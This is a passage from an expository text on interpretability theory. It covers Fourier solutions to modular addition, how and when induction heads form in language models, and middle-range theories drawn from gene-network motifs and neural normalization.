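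2. *Fast cleanup.* The loss still pushes the weights up, while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron. The test loss falls sharply until about step 10,000.
3. *Slow cleanup.* The training loss is now close to zero, so weight decay has the larger effect. The weights shrink, and test accuracy creeps up to 100 percent.

On this account, each neuron already has a leading frequency at the end of memorization, so the network doesn't suddenly discover the Fourier solution later. At that point, leftovers of the other frequencies still cause errors on new questions. The account fits the measurements well, but it doesn't follow from the equations for competition, which assume complete data and leave out weight decay.

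Experiments with corrupted data support the claim that weight decay helps networks generalize. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 2,000 neurons with $n = 113$ and replaced a tenth of the training labels with random numbers. Without weight decay, the network learned all the training labels, including the random ones, and got no test pairs right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it learned nearly all the training labels and also generalized. At 0.0005 it generalized and forgot the random labels, and at 0.001 training failed altogether.

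### Deriving the waves from the data

In their analysis, He and colleagues start by writing the weights as sums of Fourier waves. Wang and colleagues object that this assumes a connection between Fourier waves and modular addition that researchers knew about only from looking inside trained networks. They try to derive the waves from the training data instead.

For each possible first number $x$, a table records how often each second number $y$ occurs with each answer. Statistics of this kind are called *probability signatures*. If the data are complete and correct, the table for $x = 3$ pairs every $y$ with the answer $y + 3$. Multiplying a list of weights by this table shifts the list by three places and scales it by a constant. The other tables shift it by other amounts. When the weights are small, these tables determine the main part of the gradient.

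Shifting a Fourier wave gives the same wave with a different phase. In mathematical terms, the waves are eigenvectors of every shift:

$$S_x F_r = e^{2\pi i r x/n} F_r$$

Here $S_x$ is the shift by $x$ places and $F_r$ is the wave with frequency $r$. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the gradient in terms of these waves, it split into separate equations for each frequency, much like those of He and colleagues. This calculation requires no observations of a trained network.

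They also tried the method on the XOR of two numbers from 0 to 63. XOR compares the numbers' binary digits and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so 5 XOR 3 is 6. For XOR, the common eigenvectors are the Hadamard basis, a set of patterns containing only +1 and −1. In a network trained on XOR, the neurons that grew did concentrate on single Hadamard patterns.

The objection is only partly fair. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, so choosing that description didn't guarantee that one wave would outgrow the rest. He and his colleagues still had to show that it would. But a researcher with an unfamiliar task wouldn't know which patterns to use. The newer method helps with this, as long as the tables share a full set of eigenvectors. The tables for permutations don't, because the result of combining permutations depends on their order.

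### Which frequencies appear

These results do best on the third of the four tests for a theory, which is to explain why a result arises. Kunin's and He's analyses derive single-frequency neurons from the architecture, the task and gradient descent. Morwani's result nearly does this, but it assumes that training finds the best solution instead of using the update rule.

They also predict which frequencies a new network will learn. Morwani's theorem predicts that it will learn all of them, and Kunin's theory predicts the order in which it learns them if the encoding favors some over others. With a one-hot encoding, He's equations predict which frequency will dominate each neuron from the neuron's starting weights. Wang and colleagues tested a similar set of equations on a network with 50 neurons and $n = 7$. Only about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, but in 93 percent of those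 it was the predicted one. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be right a third of the time.

Even without knowing the starting weights, researchers can predict what proportion of neurons will learn each frequency. In a follow-up paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, under assumptions similar to those of the earlier theory, each neuron is equally likely to learn any of the frequencies when $n$ is odd. If $n$ is 23 and the neurons develop independently, a network with 20 neurons has about a 15 percent chance of missing any particular frequency. With 512 neurons the chance is negligible, which fits He's experiment, where all 11 frequencies appeared.

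A bigger problem is that these theories describe a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. This is McCracken's exception to the rule that networks learn only a handful of frequencies, so the theories help explain the exception but not the usual case. He's equations require neurons to develop independently, but they probably don't when the embedding is trainable, because they all take their input from the same learned vectors.

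### Other groups and deeper networks

The results extend further to other groups, where irreducible representations, which can't be broken down into smaller ones, take the place of frequencies. The follow-up by He and colleagues proves that for any finite group, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if that is different). Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the staircase theory to finite groups and to sequences of $k$ elements. They proved that two-layer networks with tiny starting weights learn one representation at a time, always choosing the one with the highest value of

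$$\frac{\|\hat{x}[\rho]\|^{k+1}}{(C_\rho\, d_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

The numerator depends on how strongly the encoding contains representation $\rho$. In the denominator, $d_\rho$ is the number of rows in its matrices, and $C_\rho$ is 1 if the representation is real and 2 if it isn't. With a one-hot encoding all the numerators are equal, so representations with small matrices have an advantage. If both are real, a 1-by-1 representation has twice the value of a 4-by-4 one when the network combines two elements, and 16 times the value when it combines five. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that networks learn smaller representations first, but had trouble detecting this order. The smaller advantage with two elements would explain why, since they studied only networks that combine two.

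Morwani's theorem is less successful for permutations of five objects. It predicts that a network with the largest margin will use all six nontrivial representations. Morwani's own networks behaved much as predicted, but Chughtai's main network used only two. This doesn't refute the theorem, because Chughtai's network used ReLU, and the theorem doesn't cover ReLU or ordinary penalties on the weights. But it shows that the prediction can fail for networks that researchers study.

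Most results on deeper networks concern what they can compute. Marchetti and colleagues calculated that a two-layer network needs at least $(k+1)2^{k-1}\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ neurons to add $k$ numbers perfectly, if each neuron raises its input to the power $k$. For $n = 23$, that is 66 neurons for two numbers and 61,952 for ten. A deeper network can avoid this growth by adding the numbers one after another or in pairs. They showed how to set the weights of such networks by hand but didn't prove that gradient descent would find them. They have some evidence that it can from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. When trained on one kind of group, these networks learned representations one by one and developed weights structured like those in the handmade solution.

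### Limits of the theories

The theories predict some cases where the Fourier solution should fail. In Wang's derivation, the activation function matters mainly through its squared term near zero. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve, has no such term, and networks that used it generalized very poorly, while networks with squaring or ReLU generalized well. But most of the stated assumptions, such as tiny starting weights, are conditions for the proofs rather than known limits of the Fourier solution, which also appears in many networks that violate them.

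The proofs also differ from practice in the update rule. Nearly all of them assume plain gradient descent, whereas researchers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's updates separately. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues compared many training rules on networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and $n = 31$. Some rules led only to memorization. All those that produced grokking led to the same Fourier algorithm, but the number of neurons involved varied widely. With standard Adam training, the first layer effectively used about 154 neurons, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When the researchers rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron, the number rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

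The more concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast afterward, while the more distributed ones were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. A standard network still used nearly all its neurons about equally when it first fitted its training data, and the concentration developed during the delay before generalization. He's equations for competition describe an earlier stage, when the weights are still tiny, so they can help explain why a neuron has its frequency but not whether the finished network will use that neuron.

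## Induction heads: from a described mechanism to a law of when they form

The theories of modular addition apply to small networks that do nothing else. Induction heads are a harder case, because they form in ordinary language models that are also learning many other things. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers worked out the mechanism first, then disagreed about what it is for, and have recently tried to predict when it forms.

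### How two heads continue a repetition

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and, further on, A again. An induction head raises the score for B as the next token. It can't do this alone, because at first the vector for B holds no information about the A in front of it. Two heads in different layers solve the problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. This marks B as "preceded by A".
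2. In a later layer, the induction head attends from the second A to positions marked "preceded by A". It copies the token it finds there, which is B, into the prediction.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and found no induction heads in models with only one layer.

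The wiring is much harder to trace in large models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behavior on random tokens repeated in the same order. The head has to attend to the token that came next last time and raise that token's score. For a sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice, the usual measure of the first property is the prefix-matching score:

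$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \text{attention}(i \to i-n+1)$$

A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention on the right token. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured eight small open models, and the best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But a high score doesn't establish that the wiring is the same. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle.

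### What Olsson and colleagues showed and what they inferred

In-context learning is a model's ability to use patterns in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Every model with more than one layer had an abrupt bump in its loss curve early in training. During the bump, induction heads formed and the models gained most of their in-context learning. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved. In small models, removing the heads after training greatly reduced in-context learning.

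The researchers graded their own evidence:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

So the claim about large models was an inference based on the shared timing, examples of induction heads that did more than literal copying, and the smooth change in measurements from small models to large ones.

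Even in small models, in-context copying depends on more than induction heads. When *Reading Without a Reader* compared ablations in the same layer, removing the MLP damaged copying about as much as removing the best induction head, or more. In the smallest Pythia model, the losses were 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head.

### Other heads and other kinds of copying

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to do the next one. Earlier work had traced this ability to *function vector heads*, whose combined output encodes the task. Adding that output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model do the task.

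Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent on both measures. But the measures were correlated, since the top function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads can therefore accidentally remove some of the function vector mechanism.

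To avoid this, they removed induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still hurt accuracy severely, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

This contradicts the view that induction heads drive few-shot learning, but not what Olsson and colleagues measured, which was how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that improvement more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three newer models. It also found that the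 damage from removing induction heads kept growing later in the text, while the damage from removing function vector heads mostly leveled off. That makes sense if induction heads mainly exploit repetition, because later in a text there is more earlier material to repeat.

Some induction heads may also turn into function vector heads during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads started with high induction scores and lost them later, and no head went the other way. They suspect that learning induction helps the model form function vector heads. A good test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

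Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that copying takes two routes. If a model splits "windowpane" into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", *token induction heads* attend to the next token, as in the original account, while *concept induction heads* attend to the end of the word and carry its meaning as a unit.

When the researchers removed the token heads from Llama-2-7B, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms. Removing the concept heads had the opposite effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either set of heads is enough for that. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it should have copied. Three of the four models they tested, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, behaved broadly this way, but removing token heads gave less clear results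 in Pythia.

Patching distinguished the concept heads from the function vector heads. The researchers took the concept heads' output from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and put it into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched function vector heads between translation prompts instead, the output changed language but kept its meaning. The categories still overlap somewhat, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function vector score.

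The original description of the two-head mechanism still holds, but the claim about its importance had to be narrowed. Token and concept heads fit a common mechanism schema, in which a head uses an earlier match to find something and copies it. The schema leaves open what counts as a match and how large a unit the head copies. Function vector heads don't obviously fit the schema, so few-shot learning needs a separate explanation.

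### A formula for the onset

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked when induction heads form. They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of text sequences in each update, and the context length $C$, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. They dated the onset from the point where the best head's prefix-matching score starts its steep rise. The number of updates before that point was approximately

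$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$, this gives

$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800$$

Each update covers $16 \times 1{,}024 = 16{,}384$ tokens, so the heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens. In three training runs with these settings, they started to form after about 3,200 updates on average. With larger batches, the heads should start to form after fewer updates but more tokens. At a batch size of 512, the prediction is about 780 updates, or about 407 million tokens.

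Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size made no detectable difference. Predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because the number of tokens is $U \times B \times C$, so $B$ and $C$ appear on both sides of the comparison. When the formula predicted updates for models left out of the fit, it explained between 77 and 93 percent of the variance, which is a better guide to its accuracy.

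The evidence on large models is also more limited than the range of sizes suggests. The researchers themselves trained no models larger than 350 million parameters. The larger models all came from the Pythia family and shared the same batch size (1,024) and context length (2,048). For those settings, the formula puts the formation of induction heads at about 390 updates, well before the step 1,000 that Yin and Steinhardt report. Part of the gap probably comes from dating the heads by when they start to form instead of when they are well established.

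The exponents 0.37 and 0.62 come from a regression, and no theory predicts them. They also depend on how onset is defined. When the researchers dated onset by the model's correct predictions instead of by attention, the exponents became 0.59 and 0.80. That version of the formula puts onset at about 9,200 updates for $B = 16$ and $C = 1{,}024$. Refitting the attention-based version on six settings, each with three random seeds, gave exponents of 0.47 and 0.59.

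### What the text has to contain

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens tend to repeat. Aoyama and colleagues held batch size and context length fixed and varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the heads stronger and made them form faster once they had started, but it had no statistically significant effect on when they started forming.

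They then separated two properties of the text. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. *Reliability* is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only A and E are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5.

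The researchers trained 60 models on generated text with different combinations of the two. The boundary between models with and without strong induction heads was roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

For heads to form, the reliability has to be about 0.37 if a tenth of the tokens are repeats, but 0.16 is enough if nine tenths are. At a reliability of 0.1, no heads formed however often tokens recurred. When the process that generated the text drew each token independently of the one before it, prefix-matching scores stayed low even with a great deal of imposed repetition, although other measures showed signs of copying.

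### Deriving the heads from gradient descent

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, started from the training process instead. Their network receives $N$ items, each followed by its label, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. This is the A B … A problem without the other complexities of natural language. The network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding to it, which keeps the signals separate.

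If each item is a list of $D$ numbers, the network has $28D^2$ weights, or 28 million when $D = 1{,}000$. The researchers proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the value of $D$.

The proof uses the symmetry of the data. The items, labels and position codes are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, and the average gradient has the same symmetry. If a block of weights $W$ satisfies $EWE^\top = W$ for every rotation or reflection $E$, it must be a single number times the identity matrix. Other blocks must be zero, and the blocks that deal with positions have two numbers each, because the position codes of an item and its label are related in a fixed way. This leaves 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output. Since the weights start at zero, they have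 this form from the start, and every update preserves it.

In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers ended up large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches.
- $\gamma$ turns the retrieved label into the output.

Together these three form an induction head. When the researchers froze the other 16 at zero, the head formed slightly sooner. The researchers observed that only these three matter, but their proof does not show it.

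They then proved that, with only these three free to change, $\gamma$ emerges first, after a time proportional to $N$. $\beta$ and then $\alpha$ follow, both after a time proportional to $N^2$ when $N$ is large. Before training, attention spreads over the whole context, so the right label makes up only about $1/N$ of what the network retrieves. This is still slightly useful, so $\gamma$ starts to grow. $\beta$ grows more slowly at first because the second layer depends on the faint trace of each item that the untrained first layer leaves at the item's label. That trace is also proportional to $1/N$, so the push on $\beta$ is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, $\alpha$ gets a strong push and follows quickly.

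These results depend on the strong assumptions that all weights start at exactly zero and that each update uses the average over all possible data instead of a batch. The proof about timing also assumes continuous training, vectors at right angles to one another, and a question that is always about the last pair in the list. The predicted order might not hold in a language model, where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons and could develop earlier.

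### Whether longer contexts speed up or delay the heads

The two results seem to conflict. The formula predicts that doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about a third, while the derivation predicts that doubling the number of pairs eventually quadruples the wait.

The two studies measure different things. In the task that Muşat and colleagues studied, only the final prediction counts, so each extra pair is another distraction. A language model predicts every token, so a longer context gives it more predictions per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits eventually level off, after which the difficulty of finding the right earlier token matters more. They saw a possible delay in induction head formation with very long contexts in their runs, but they regard this explanation as only plausible. If it's right, their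 formula applies only up to the context length at which retrieval gets too hard.

The formula must also fail for large enough batches. Averaging over all possible data amounts to using an infinitely large batch, for which the formula predicts an onset after zero updates, which is impossible. In the experiments, the onset already moved little once the batch size passed 128. The derivation may be a better guide for batches that large.

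One test would be to double the context and halve the batch, which keeps the number of tokens per update the same. The formula predicts about 16 percent fewer updates, or 8 percent fewer with the refitted exponents. If retrieval difficulty dominates, the number of updates should rise instead. The two results are compatible, but they will not be unified until someone finds where one pattern changes to the other.

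### Steady accumulation

Induction heads form abruptly, which might suggest that a few special training examples trigger them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested this by estimating how much each training sample contributed to particular heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models after removing or duplicating some of the most influential samples, at most a tenth of the total. Induction heads formed later when these samples were removed and earlier when they were duplicated, while removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. The influential samples were often highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML or the same few letters over and over.

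But these samples were spread evenly over the training steps examined, rather than concentrated around the onset, and samples from earlier or later steps worked when the researchers substituted them during the critical period. The models also ended with similar induction scores whether the researchers removed or duplicated the samples. Even with 95 percent of the samples masked during that period, the scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues concluded that the heads form through steady accumulation, with an abrupt change once the model has seen enough.

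The onset formula has a similar form, with onset occurring when $U B^{0.37} C^{0.62}$ reaches about 574,000. If masking 95 percent of the samples works like using a batch a twentieth of the size, onset should take about three times as many updates, but the heads should still form.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) gave repeated patterns more weight at different points in a small language model's training. Doing so as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier. This result is compatible with the substitution experiment by Chen and colleagues, though it appears to contradict it, because the two experiments varied different things. Chen and colleagues varied where the samples came from, while the model still saw them during the same period, whereas Lee and colleagues varied when the extra weight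 was applied. Useful samples can be available throughout training and still have more effect at some stages than at others.

The retraining experiments also strengthen one of Olsson's claims, because speeding up or delaying induction heads changed in-context learning in the same direction. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same measure of in-context learning as Olsson, based on the loss late in a text, so the result is not evidence that induction heads drive few-shot learning. The repetitive samples may also have affected in-context learning other than through induction heads.

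### Between a formula and an explanation

The explanation of induction heads is closer to a theory than the explanations of most other circuits in language models. The formula passes the first two of the four tests, at least for models like those in the study. Someone planning a new training run can insert two numbers and get a prediction definite enough to be proved wrong. The formula does less well on the fourth test because, although the researchers mapped how much repetition the heads need, nobody knows at what context length or batch size it stops working.

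The formula fails the third test because it doesn't explain why the onset comes when it does. The derivation does explain this, but only for a network that starts at zero and learns a single artificial task. The formula is in much the same position as Kepler's rule before Newton, or a slightly worse one, because its exponents depend on how onset is defined. A theory that joined the two results would have to derive the exponents from the statistics of text and the noise in finite batches, and predict where they stop applying.

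Even that would be a theory only of when one kind of copying starts. Neither the formula nor the derivation predicts that some heads will later turn into function vector heads, or how much a large model will rely on those that remain induction heads. Researchers still have to find that out by ablation, one model at a time.

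## Network motifs and canonical computations as middle-range theory

The formula for when induction heads form is more general than a description of one network, but it covers only one kind of head. In *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range* (1949), the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that a young science should work on theories of about this scope. He placed them between the working hypotheses of everyday research and systems meant to explain all of social life.

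One of Merton's examples is the theory of relative deprivation, according to which people judge their situation by comparing themselves with others. The theory predicts that a family with heavy losses in a disaster may feel less deprived than a family with lighter losses if the first family's neighbors lost even more, whereas common sense suggests that families feel more deprived the more they lose. Research on disasters supported the theory, finding that the feeling of being better off than others increased with people's losses and declined only in the worst-hit group. The same theory applies to many other situations, but nobody expects it to explain all social behavior.

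Merton thought bare descriptions were too isolated, because a theory's assumptions should lead to several generalizations, not just restate one. He thought the grand systems were too remote from any particular behavior to explain it. They were also premature, since sociology had perhaps not yet found its Kepler, and even physics consisted of many special theories that didn't fit together. But Merton wanted sociologists to go beyond special theories, which might contradict one another, and expected them to combine these gradually into more general ones.

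Esser, in *Theorien mittlerer Reichweite*, calls the concept of middle-range theory needlessly vague. Almost any claim has a limited scope, so the label is only informative if the theory specifies its scope. Two well-developed candidates from biology and neuroscience, network motifs and canonical computations, show how hard it is to specify that scope.

### Counting patterns in a network

Genes switch one another on and off through proteins called transcription factors, and biologists draw these interactions as a network of arrows. Milo and colleagues (2002), in *Network Motifs*, searched such networks for *network motifs*, which are small patterns of arrows that occur more often than chance would produce. Their method has three steps:

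1. Count every pattern of three or four connected nodes. With three nodes there are 13 possible patterns.
2. Make 1,000 randomized networks by repeatedly choosing two arrows, such as A → B and C → D, and swapping their targets to get A → D and C → B. Every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows, so a pattern can't stand out merely because a few nodes have many connections.
3. Keep the patterns that have less than a 1 percent chance of occurring as often in a randomized network as in the real one.

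In the bacterium *E. coli*, only one three-node pattern qualified as a motif, the *feed-forward loop*, in which X regulates Y, and both X and Y regulate Z. It occurred 40 times, compared with 7 ± 3 times in the randomized networks. The loop was also unusually common in yeast, but it was rarer than expected in food webs.

What the loop does depends on how Z combines its inputs. Suppose that X activates Y, and that the cell makes Z only when X and Y are both present in sufficient amounts. Chou (2018), in *Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feed-forward loops*, gives a numerical example in which a signal switches X on and Y then builds up according to

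$$\frac{d[Y]}{dt} = 0.2 - 0.2\,[Y], \qquad\text{so}\qquad [Y] = 1 - e^{-0.2t}$$

Production of Z starts when $[Y]$ passes 0.5, which takes about 3.5 units of time. A pulse that lasts 3 units raises $[Y]$ only to 0.45, so the cell makes no Z. A pulse that lasts 40 units produces Z after the delay. When the signal ends, X switches off and production stops immediately. The loop therefore filters out brief signals but responds at once when a long one ends.

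In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element* (2003), Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon looked for this behavior in living *E. coli*, which use such a loop to control the genes for digesting the sugar arabinose. They added or removed the signaling molecule cAMP and tracked the response with a fluorescent protein. The genes switched on after about 20 minutes but switched off without a delay. Stray pulses of cAMP in the bacterium's natural environment last about as long as the delay, so the loop could plausibly keep the bacterium from making enzymes it doesn't need.

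Similar genes in different organisms often sit in feed-forward loops with unrelated regulators, which suggests that the pattern evolved many times. Common ancestry, which explains why organisms share the genetic code, mostly doesn't explain why these loops are so frequent.

### What counts as chance

Whether a pattern is surprisingly common depends on the *null model*, a description of what networks would look like if nothing had favored the pattern. Milo and colleagues had also found motifs in the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* by comparing it with randomized networks. In *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004) objected that the randomized networks ignored distance, whereas neurons tend to connect to their neighbors. They placed 900 nodes on a grid and linked them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to be linked. No rule favored any pattern, yet all three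 motifs from the worm were significantly overrepresented.

They also grew networks by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. The feed-forward loop was overrepresented under one version of this rule and underrepresented under another. Growth alone can therefore make a pattern look as if selection had favored or opposed it.

In *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*, Itzkovitz and Alon replied by calculating which patterns distance alone would produce. In a large network of this kind, every pattern with at least as many arrows as nodes becomes a motif, but real networks usually have only some of these motifs. Distance alone also produces one feedback loop (X → Y → Z → X) for every three feed-forward loops, and the worm has far fewer feedback loops than that. The reply only partly succeeds. For patterns without two-way connections, the worm's full network resembles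 a distance-based model in which most arrows point the same way, as they might if signals mainly travel from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons. The model does not match the worm's two-way connections or its network of strong connections.

The objection about distance is weaker for gene networks, where Artzy-Randrup and colleagues themselves consider a spatial null model unsuitable. But the general problem of choosing a null model remains. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) kept the worm's wiring fixed and asked whether excitatory and inhibitory connections form unusual patterns within it. When they shuffled which chemical transmitter each neuron uses, 49 patterns were overrepresented. When they shuffled the signs of the connections directly, 179 were, and two patterns switched from overrepresented to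 underrepresented. Most of the original 49 remained significant, but the number of patterns in the catalogue depended on the null model.

### One wiring, several behaviors

Even a pattern that is common for a good reason may do different things in different systems. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, the feed-forward loop responds as soon as the signal starts and continues for a while after it ends, the reverse of its behavior in the arabinose system. *E. coli* uses this version of the loop to control the genes for its flagella.

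Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs*, made the same point about the bi-fan, in which two regulators both control the same two targets. They simulated five variants based on examples from yeast. Given steady inputs, one variant passed them through, another needed both to respond, and a third needed only one. They concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behavior and that biologists can't infer its function without measuring how strongly and quickly its parts interact. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* extended this finding to nearly 17 million simulated three-gene circuits. Each of the 104 possible wiring patterns could perform at least 12 functions, and nearly 90 percent could perform more than 100.

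*Form and function in gene regulatory networks* replies that these results depend on defining a function as a specific pattern of gene activity. Wiring does constrain more general properties, such as how many final states a circuit can settle into from different starting points. Circuits with feedback loops divide up the starting points very differently from simple feed-forward loops, which are highly stable. But this regularity wouldn't help a biologist work out whether a loop in a new bacterium delays switching on or switching off.

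The theory that feed-forward loops filter out brief signals is therefore defensible only for loops in which X and Y are both activators and Z needs both. The delay depends on how fast Y accumulates and how much of it Z requires. Within this limit, the theory predicts the behavior of loops that nobody has measured. It is less certain why evolution favored the loop. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) still describes the biological importance of the delay as a hypothesis.

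### Normalization in the brain

Neuroscientists have a second kind of middle-range theory, which starts from a computation instead of a wiring pattern. In *Normalization as a canonical neural computation* (2012), Matteo Carandini and David Heeger argued that many parts of the brain divide each neuron's response by the combined activity of a group of neurons. The response of neuron $j$ is

$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

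where $D_j$ is the neuron's own input, the sum covers the whole group, and $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and $n$ are constants that researchers fit to the data.

Suppose that a group has only two neurons, one for vertical lines and one for horizontal lines, with $\gamma = 100$, $\sigma = 10$ and $n = 2$. Each neuron's input is the contrast of its preferred lines:

| Vertical contrast | Horizontal contrast | Response of vertical neuron | Response of horizontal neuron |
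|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 19 | 76 |
| 20 | 10 | 67 | 17 |
| 40 | 20 | 76 | 19 |

Doubling the vertical contrast from 20 to 40 barely increases the response, because the neuron is already close to its maximum. Adding strong horizontal lines cuts the vertical neuron's response from 80 to 19, although those lines alone would not excite it. In the last two rows, both contrasts double but the vertical neuron's response stays four times the other neuron's, so the pair signals the same mixture of lines in brighter or dimmer conditions.

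Carandini and Heeger found that versions of this equation describe the fruit fly's sense of smell, the retina, several visual areas of the cortex, and the effects of attention. They thought it unlikely that a single biological mechanism was responsible in every case. In flies, normalization depends on inhibition through the transmitter GABA. But in the visual cortex of cats, Katzner, Busse and Carandini (2011) found that blocking the main fast type of GABA receptor didn't weaken the suppression of one set of lines by another.

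In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), Mazviita Chirimuuta concluded from this diversity that the equation explains something without describing a mechanism. On this view, such different neurons behave alike because of what normalization is good for, which is using a neuron's limited range of responses efficiently and reducing redundancy between neurons. A list of the neurons' receptors would not explain the similarity, and adding biological detail would not improve the explanation.

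David Kaplan gave the mechanists' reply in *Neural computation, multiple realizability, and the prospects for mechanistic explanation* (2017). He argued that two mechanisms for one computation call for two mechanistic explanations, each with a narrower scope. A mechanistic explanation doesn't have to cover every system that behaves similarly. A mechanist can add that a benefit of normalization doesn't explain why a brain has it unless there is evidence that evolution, development or learning favored it for that benefit.

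The two sides are partly answering different questions. Efficiency could explain why normalization is so common, but only the mechanism shows how to disrupt it. The equation alone would have correctly predicted how the cat's neurons respond to overlapping lines, but a researcher who knew both the equation and the fly's mechanism would have wrongly predicted the effect of blocking GABA receptors in the cat. The equation generalizes well across inputs but badly across interventions, which matters for using a similar theory to control a system.

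### Recurring patterns in trained networks

Transformers contain something very like normalization. An attention head converts its scores $s_j$ for the earlier tokens into weights, $e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. But engineers built this formula into the architecture, so its presence in every transformer is not evidence of what training produces.

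In 2020, Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of motifs from biology to describe patterns that training produces in neural networks. One is *equivariance*, in which neurons such as the curve detectors have nearly the same weights, rotated or reflected. Another is *union over cases*. In InceptionV1, separate neurons detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right and inhibit each other, and a later neuron responds to either. The researchers identified these motifs by inspecting the weights, without comparing their frequency to that in randomized networks.

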